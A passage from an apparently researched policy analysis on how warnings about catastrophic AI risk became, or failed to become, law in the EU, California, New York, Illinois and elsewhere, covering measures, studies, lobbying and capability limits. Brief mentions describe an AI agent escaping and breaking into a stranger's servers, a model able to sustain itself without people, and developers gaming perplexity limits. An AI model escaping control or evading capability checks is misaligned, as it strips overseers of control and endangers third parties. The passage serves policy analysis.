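| Loss of control | EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same | 4 |
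| AI that improves itself | EU Code of Practice | Consider it as a possible source of other risks | 2, with a binding duty behind it |
| AI in nuclear command | US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638; Biden and Xi in Lima | Nothing from developers; a human decides on nuclear use | 2 |

Weapons have the widest legal coverage. Every American bill that CSIS compared includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so does the EU's Code. The gap is in small, specialised models. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models and the state laws apply only above 10^26 operations, so a model trained only on DNA data could fall outside all of them, even if it were more useful than a chatbot to someone making a weapon. President Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold for such models, but neither the EU's Act nor any of the three state laws has one.

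California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs the model step by step, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, however much damage it does. The EU's Code includes help with cyberattacks, so it covers both cases.

The EU requires a developer to assess and mitigate the risk of loss of control, and California requires a large developer to explain how it manages that risk and then to do what it said. Neither law makes a model's escape a violation in itself. If a developer tests carefully and takes every precaution it promised, but an agent still gets out and breaks into a stranger's servers, the developer has probably breached neither law. It may have to report the escape, though in California only if the agent injures somebody or the incident meets another of the statute's narrow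 conditions. Loss of control could reach the fifth step if California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on SB 53 and succeeds.

AI that improves itself is harder to classify, because neither SB 53 nor the four duties in the EU's Act mention it. Besides the EU's Code, California law can create a duty indirectly, because the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework. By December 2025, six companies' frameworks treated automated AI research as a danger, so the larger companies among them may have made an enforceable promise. But a company could argue that the law covers only catastrophic risk as it defines the term, or it could delete the promise and publish its reasons.

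### Nuclear command: a statute without a duty

Although Congress passed section 1638, its heading calls it a "sense of Congress", the form in which legislators record an opinion. The first half of the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* recommends AI, stating that careful use could strengthen strategic communications and early-warning networks. The policy on human decisions follows, with no consequence for a breach. The section therefore belongs with the Lima sentence at the second step, as a promise that nobody can enforce.

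The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if states agree on operational safeguards that put the broad principle into practice. For example, an agreement might forbid software from recommending a strike until two independent sensors have confirmed an attack. Unlike a general commitment to human "control", such a rule is specific enough that officers could train for it and inspectors might be able to check parts of it.

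Congress was considering firmer rules on military AI in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) lists nuclear command, control and communications among the "high-consequence" uses of AI that the defence secretary would designate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved separate rules requiring autonomous weapons to have fail-safes for manual control and a way for operators to intervene or end an operation. The panel's rules would require something close to the shutdown capability for weapons that Governor Newsom had vetoed as a requirement for commercial models.

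None of this was law when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add protections to the defence bill for 2027. That bill is a realistic route, because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has come through the annual defence act, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping the systems controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

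### The measures

The same scale gives a sharper division when applied to types of measure.

| Measure | Furthest point reached | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Law in California; New York and Illinois to follow | 4 |
| Assess and reduce severe risks | Law in the EU | 4 |
| Report serious incidents | Law in the EU and California | 4 |
| Protect model weights | Law in the EU | 4 |
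| Yearly outside audit | Illinois statute, from January 2028 | Enacted, not yet binding |
| Outside evaluation before release | EU Code, with exceptions; voluntary schemes in the US and Britain | 2, with a binding duty behind it in the EU |
| Hold back a model whose risk is too high | Seoul commitments; EU Code | 2, with a binding duty behind it in the EU |
| Build in a way to shut the model down | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | 1 |
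| Obtain a licence based on catastrophic risk | Altman's request to the US Senate and later proposals | 1 |
| Keep within a limit on capability or pace | Proposals by companies and legislators | 1 |

The top of the table matches the main finding of CSIS, which compared the measures in nine texts. All nine include developing and publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and mitigating them. Eight include model security; the exception is a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Seven include whistleblower protections, and only SB 1047 includes a shutdown requirement.

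The nine texts show less agreement than their number suggests. Three are now statutes, in California, New York and Illinois. The rest are a vetoed Californian bill, bills that were still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and the Anthropic proposal. States also copied from one another's texts, and CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect" after SB 53 set a benchmark that other states could accept. This shared wording makes the nine texts weaker evidence of a global consensus than if they had been drafted separately. The comparison also ends in June 2026 and dates the start of SB 53 a year late.

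Legislators agree least on outside audits. Michigan's bill requires them, while Massachusetts, like California, asks developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted laws based on independent verification organisations. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same model and would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

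The lower rows need some qualification because the European Commission has been able to order recalls since August, a power that may resemble shutdown. The Commission orders a recall after a finding about a particular model, whereas SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to build, before anything went wrong, the means to shut its models down.

Withholding a dangerous model also did not become a general duty. CSIS points out that Anthropic acted in line with the Seoul pledge when it kept Mythos from the general public in April 2026, but that no authority could have compelled it to do so. The Commerce Department's letter that June did bind the company, but it was a one-off order.

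### What happens when researchers count documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many US federal documents address each of 24 risks. It covers 684 documents from the AGORA database whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on every risk, giving 1 for no coverage, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for clear, specific measures, usually a paragraph or more.

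| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of those, documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 or 160 (16% or 23%) | 48 or 62 (43% or 39%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 (11%) |

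The third row has two possible answers because the study's appendix swaps the descriptions of this category and of fraud, so it is unclear which figures belong to each. On either reading, federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks about three or four times as often as AI pursuing its own goals. The study has no separate category for AI that improves itself. Its definition of dangerous capabilities includes the ability to develop AI as one item, so we can't tell from the study how many documents address it.

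These figures measure attention, which is a poor guide to legal force. They count a bill that died in committee the same as a statute, and a single clause the same as a major executive order. The 684 documents exclude state laws such as SB 53. AGORA also mostly excludes general laws, such as the criminal law on biological weapons, and it cannot include classified documents.

The coding has weaknesses too. Before the mapping began, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project with CSET, found that the chosen model tended to code a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. Its *AI Governance Map* sets aside the result for "governance failure" because the model did not apply the category well enough. Hung and colleagues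 count governance failure as the second most mentioned risk, with 267 documents, but that figure deserves little weight.

An informal exercise posted on an online forum in 2026 tried to account for enforcement. It scored 21 instruments against 29 risks, from 0 for silence to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, and the average was 0.64. Although the scale reserves its top mark for enforcement, Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control and the EU's AI Act scored 1.3, because a text that covers many sub-risks in detail gets a higher average. The design also partly explains the low overall average, since a law on pathogens loses marks for not covering unemployment.

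Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring legal force in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the primary texts, as they stood on 30 July 2026, of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and sorted the provisions into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. None of the nineteen jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

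Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on use usually applies only after someone has misused the model. A limit on capability would apply earlier, but it needs a measure of capability that a court would accept. Their percentage gives a minor paperwork rule the same weight as a duty to test for bioweapons. It also excludes the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

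### Do experts favour the measures that became law?

The 24 experts in the RAND study by Romanosky and colleagues preferred voluntary standards and incentives for disclosure to mandatory audits and standards, though without much enthusiasm. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, learn how the others answered and then reconsider. By the last round, in February 2025, the panel had grown more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible. It also rated government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising measures.

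The experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) were much more supportive of outside scrutiny. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it. The range was 70% to 91% for incident reporting and the sharing of security information, and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. Almost all (98%) thought audits and incident reporting were technically feasible.

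The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies covered different questions. Respondents to the 2024 survey judged whether a measure would work and was technically possible. The RAND panel judged whether categories of law and policy were desirable and feasible, and doubted that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. An expert could consistently believe that a good audit would catch a dangerous model and that a law requiring audits would fail in Congress or produce bad audits. Both studies recorded informed opinion about measures that hardly anyone had tried, and neither tracked what happened after a law took effect.

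Judged against what legislators enacted, the experts' preferences match only in part:

- Incident reporting has strong support in the survey and is now law in the EU and California.
- Whistleblower protection also has support, and California and Illinois included it, but New York took it out.
- Safety frameworks began as the kind of voluntary standard that the RAND panel preferred. Legislators then made them compulsory, which moved them towards a category the panel disliked.
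- Outside audit divides the experts, and so far only a few legislatures have adopted anything like it.

Romanosky and colleagues also suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect outside researchers who look for flaws in a model from lawsuits. Whistleblower laws do not cover these researchers because they protect people inside the company. The RAND panel has done fairly well on timing. Congress has still passed no comprehensive law, and the study's advice to look to the states fits what followed. But Illinois legislators adopted a mandatory audit almost unanimously 16 months after the panel finished, so the low rating for that category was a poor guide to what one state would accept.

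A larger Delphi study supports the case for binding rules, though it did not compare particular laws. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if current trends continued, and thought that voluntary action by developers needed to be backed by rules and enforcement. "Catastrophic" has a broader meaning here than in the state laws. The experts considered financial and intangible harms, such as lost privacy, as well as deaths, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of the chance of 50 deaths in one incident.

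### Proposals to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

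Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4. At 50% it is 2, so a lower number means better prediction. One advantage is that a developer can calculate perplexity from any fixed set of texts, without deciding which dangerous skills to test for. Perplexity also measures something the model can do, whereas training compute measures how much work went into it.

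Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This last objection is serious because such training can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

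No government has enacted these company proposals. An agreement between the laboratories alone would be voluntary, like the commitment they made in Seoul, and competitors who agree to hold back their products might also face questions under competition law. A government could make the agreement binding, but whoever judged whether there were "adequate safeguards" would then have much the same power as the licensing agency that Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.

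### Whether governments could still stop later

Legislators who prefer to start with reporting duties can say that they will add stricter measures if the evidence calls for them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether they will still be able to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. The August 2026 paper sets out what major governments would need if they decided to restrain AI development: a ban on training above a set amount of compute, chips gathered in monitored data centres, limits on some research, and inspections that rival states trust.

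It then lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability. Barnett classes four as reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies, and six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. Barnett classes the other five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new methods that need far less compute, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can sustain itself without people.

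Algorithmic progress weakens the compute thresholds in existing laws. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets its at 10^25. At the slow rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. At the fast rate, that would take about seven months. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year, while lowering it covers more and more developers until monitoring them all becomes impractical.

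Development matters more than it may seem because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that governments should act before such a model exists by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding ways to monitor chip use, requiring developers to report on capabilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China.

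The EU and California already require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The duty to report large computing clusters, which would have helped governments find the chips, ended when President Biden's order was revoked.

Barnett says the recommendations have relatively minor drawbacks. That is doubtful, because steering small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few cloud companies. The definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, since it includes any model that can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, so some 2026 models may come close to meeting this definition. The less burdensome plan of never training such a model would then be nearly impossible to carry out.

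The case also depends on what a government might want later. Barnett accepts that close monitoring of training is less relevant to governments that will settle for less assurance, for example through liability or reports on companies' safety frameworks. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have mostly chosen laws of that kind. They may never need an inventory of chips if they keep to those laws, but a government that later decides training has to stop will not be able to locate the hardware from incident reports and published frameworks.

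## Why some warnings became law and others did not

No single explanation accounts for which warnings became law. The practices of the largest companies explain much about what the laws require. Lobbying helps explain which clauses legislators dropped, and pending bills and sudden events mostly explain the timing. Each explanation fails in at least one important case.

### What companies already did

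CSIS finds that modest state bills resembling industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Safety frameworks fit this pattern. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, sixteen companies promised them in May 2024, and California required them in September 2025.

Other measures fit this pattern less well. The same sixteen companies promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but New York's legislators took a similar duty out of the RAISE Act in March 2026. This was possibly because companies had more reason to resist a duty to withhold a finished product, which can lose them customers, than a duty to publish a document, which costs little. The EU, however, required adequate security for model weights, even though companies had disclosed less about protecting them than about any other White House promise.

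Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS report with Aalok Mehta, uses the term "coevolution" for the way governments and companies shaped one another's rules. She and Mehta doubt the main rival account, the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because companies want access to the EU's market. They point out that President Biden's order of October 2023 came before the deal on the AI Act, and that the order's compute threshold became a reference point for most state bills and for the EU's negotiators. They add that the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on the American and European texts at the same time. Some of the groups shared funders, and American state legislators coordinated their bills.

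The second reason is more convincing. The European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, four months before Biden's order, but those duties had no compute threshold. Coevolution is also compatible with European influence, as Caroli and Mehta accept. If a company revised its framework to satisfy the EU, a European requirement could become the "industry practice" that an American legislator later copied.

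Caroli's coevolution account is hard to disprove, because almost any similarity between two laws supports it. China offers a partial check, since the American companies and Western researchers in the account presumably had little say in China's rules. China's binding duties mainly concern political content and other harms that Western laws on frontier models do not cover. Coevolution would predict this difference, but the difference in political systems would also explain it.

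### Bills already under way

The EU could act quickly on large models because the AI Act had been before its legislators since April 2021, and adding a chapter is much easier than starting a new law. The drawback, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), was that general-purpose AI entered the negotiations so late that legislators left the details to a code of practice, which gave companies another chance to influence the rules.

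A pending bill gives politicians an opportunity to create a duty, but they still have to want one, and they can use the bill for the opposite policy instead. In May 2025 the US House used a budget bill to try to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament in November 2026, but ministers had not used it to impose duties on frontier developers for the dangers of their models.

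### Rivalry and the fear of losing investment

J. D. Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Jonathan Reynolds made a related argument against a British testing law in December 2026. Britain is the clearest example supporting their position, because ministers there reportedly delayed the government's bill in early 2025 partly to keep the country attractive to AI companies.

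*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted how often such arguments appear in the news. The sample was 25 articles researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 Reuters articles published around the time of the British, Korean and French summits. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, and appeals to competitiveness in 12. When a government repeated the industry's framing, competitiveness was the argument that most often accompanied it. These counts show that the arguments are familiar but cannot show that a minister acted on them, and Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim.

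California is the main counterexample, because it passed SB 53 despite having more AI investment to lose than almost anywhere else. Companies may threaten to leave, but moving their headquarters would not exempt them, since the law also covers developers based elsewhere. Rivalry with China can also lead to restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, citing, among other grounds, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use them. Fear of a rival seems to make governments less likely to impose general duties on domestic companies but more likely to impose controls on foreigners.

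### What studies of lobbying found

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate influence on the EU, reported in late 2023 that corporate interests accounted for 66% of meetings on the AI Act with members of the European Parliament and 86% of those with senior Commission officials. The group later put the corporate share of those officials' meetings on AI during 2023 at 78% (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Meta had also sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes.

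Meeting counts measure lobbyists' access to officials, which did not always bring success. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, follows the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang reconstructed the sequence from drafts, company position papers, lobbying records and news reports, then checked which explanation fitted each stage. Large American companies lobbied intensively until June 2023, but Parliament's text became stricter. The negotiations turned in the industry's favour only after European start-ups, above all Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined the lobbying. Wang attributes the start-ups' success to exclusive access to their own governments, credible technical information, and aims that matched the EU's wish for technological independence.

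There is good evidence of that access. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. The founder of Dust, a French start-up, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had seen the state announce something based on what he had said a week earlier.

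But both the lobbyists and the stage of the negotiations changed between June and December. Parliament could adopt its own position in June without the member states, whereas the final deal in December needed their agreement. France and Germany might therefore have softened the text even if Mistral had never hired a lobbyist. They did not get everything they wanted, because the Act kept binding duties for the largest models, though Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final version "perfectly manageable".

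The evidence on the Code of Practice is more direct. For *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl interviewed insiders and compared confidential lobby papers with successive drafts. Companies that build models had special workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, which about 350 other organisations did not attend. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. A match between a request and a later draft is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, although the drafters may have had their own reasons for the change.

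Nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight remained on the compulsory list. The best-documented lobbying success therefore weakened protection against the kind of present harm that Kamala Harris had described in London. One insider said that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but far less strongly than they resisted the rules on copyright.

*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the AI Office of favouring American companies during the drafting, while others praised its inclusivity but found the pace and technical detail a barrier. The US government also applied pressure with a letter opposing the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer than the first to supporting Europe's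 "innovation and economic goals".

CSIS links the removal of outside audits from the California and New York bills to industry opposition, though Illinois legislators kept the audit. Lobbying cannot explain why the EU has no shutdown duty, because CSIS reports that even the legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered one.

News coverage is a poor guide to how much lobbying takes place. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters sample, so how common it looks depends largely on which articles are chosen. Labeling the articles also required a lot of interpretation. The two people who read each one initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles.

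### Calling the danger a security problem

The way officials describe a risk may affect which powers a government uses. When they describe weapons and cyberattacks as security threats, an administration can use classified tests and export controls without asking legislators for a new law. Security agencies are also used to working in secret, which suits private reviews better than published rules. This may partly explain why the White House declined to release the framework in August 2026. California, however, addressed many of the same dangers through public documents, so the subject itself did not require secrecy.

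Most research on AI and political language has examined questions other than why some warnings became law. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for ideas that favour the industry's view of the public interest. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, a research institute critical of the industry. Close reading like this can identify assumptions that speakers share, but to show that those assumptions changed a law, a researcher would also need to trace their influence on drafts and votes.

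### Uncertainty, events and executive power

Another reason for choosing disclosure over prohibition, according to Governor Newsom's experts and the defenders of SB 53, is that nobody knew enough to write good technical limits. This explanation fits California, but the EU faced the same uncertainty and still required companies to reduce systemic risks. In both places, companies largely set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Uncertainty therefore better explains who set the criteria than whether a law went beyond disclosure.

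A visible event can prompt a government to act when arguments have not. CSIS attributes the White House's interest in reviewing models to the restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, then spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed in June was voluntary. European officials asked questions about the intrusion into Hugging Face, disclosed in July, but no legislature had passed a new duty in response by early December. SB 53, by contrast, became law without a comparable accident.

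Executives can respond to such events within days, but their measures may not last. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, and Biden's reporting duty lasted about a year. CSIS, by contrast, describes the state disclosure laws as a durable expression of concern about safety. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Biden's compute threshold outlived his order because state legislators adopted it, and New York replaced the text of the RAISE Act before it took effect. A statute is harder to undo than an order, but legislators can still weaken it when the politics change.

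### Do repeated declarations weaken one another?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that international declarations on AI have become so common that they are losing their force. Floridi compares this with printing money: each new note is worth less if the economy produces nothing more. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments and international bodies keep issuing urgent declarations, partly to show that they matter.
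2. Little or no enforcement follows.
3. Companies and officials learn to discount the next declaration.
4. The wider public sees all this activity, assumes that somebody is in charge, and puts less pressure on politicians to pass laws.

In Aesop's fable the boy lies about the wolf, but in Floridi's version the wolf is real, and people stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning.

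Floridi opposes only some voluntary texts. "Iterative" texts lead towards binding law, as early data protection principles did in Europe, while "substitutive" texts take the place of binding law. Four features help distinguish them: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding instrument, named responsibilities, and some monitoring. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and Floridi puts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts in that category. Evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would disprove the argument.

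Some of the record supports Floridi. None of the four summits led to a treaty, and the ministers in Seoul never produced the common risk thresholds they had discussed. Britain, which hosted the first summit, still has no law on frontier models.

But the EU and three American states passed binding laws while governments issued more declarations. This contradicts the broad claim that declarations prevent legislation. It does not refute Floridi's narrower claim about international agreements, because no summit text has become one.

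The fable also fits the summits imperfectly, because governments did not keep repeating the same alarm. They warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and named severe risks in Seoul, but left such risks out of the Paris and New Delhi statements. Since the later texts dropped the warning, they cannot show that audiences had stopped listening to it. The companies' promises in Seoul were also more useful than Floridi's verdict on the ministers' statement suggests. They named the companies responsible and set a deadline, and legislators later required similar documents.

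Floridi cites research in fields from tornadoes to cybersecurity showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows. We can't infer from this how much ministers or AI companies discount summit declarations. Interviewing them before and after each summit would be a better test.

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms AI already causes, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that such talk strengthens the case for current regulation by drawing attention to a wider range of risks. Ursula von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement in September 2023 is an example, since the AI Act mostly deals with more ordinary dangers.

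### The case for waiting

Rishi Sunak's argument in 2023 against rushing to regulate is strongest where an early mistake could last. One version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate category for models distilled from larger ones at a cost of at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added it because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The category would have missed an equally capable model made cheaply by another method. Legislators later removed it, but if the act had become law sooner, it might have included this reaction to one product.

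Some critics worry that interest groups would control the rules. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rapid innovation, the industry's superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few companies make AI regulation especially easy for industry to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens many established groups, including those in law, media and health care. These groups might therefore press a central regulator to protect their incomes in the name of safety.

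Small developers are another concern, since a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers a large company can. Companies also needed time to find out what a useful safety framework contained. A reader made a version of this argument in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter published after the Seoul summit, pointing out that regulators in many industries later made voluntary practices compulsory. A company that abandons a public promise can also lose trust or face claims that it misled customers.

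The newsletter itself argues that companies can break voluntary promises without serious consequences and that the pursuit of profit can weaken those promises. This prediction held up fairly well, since several leading companies had loosened their pledges to pause by July 2026. The argument about capture also applies to waiting, because voluntary rules give companies even more control. Legislators have also found ways to protect small firms. Michigan's pending bill covers models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, but only if the developer's models together cost over $100 million in the previous year. Most of the texts CSIS compared also let authorities update the compute threshold.

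Legislators had more reason to wait before setting technical limits than before requiring incident reports. They can require reports without much technical knowledge and use them when they write the next law.

### What a few cases can establish

The plausible explanations outnumber the independent cases available to test them. For example, fear of losing investment, the wish to stay close to Washington and the dispute over copyright could each explain Britain's delay. The three state laws are also closer to one case than to three, because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California.

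SB 1047 and SB 53 offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both bills had the same author and the same compute threshold, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties. This suggests that the weight of the duties mattered. But by the time he signed SB 53, Newsom also had an expert report that he had commissioned, and a new president had revoked the federal reporting duty, so the lighter duties may not have been his only reason for signing.

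Illinois shows that an American legislature can make outside audits compulsory, and California shows that a government with leading AI companies on its territory can regulate them. Neither case is evidence of how often others will do the same. Michigan's bill, which also requires an audit, may provide some. If legislators there remove the audit under pressure from companies, as California's did, Illinois will look more like an exception.
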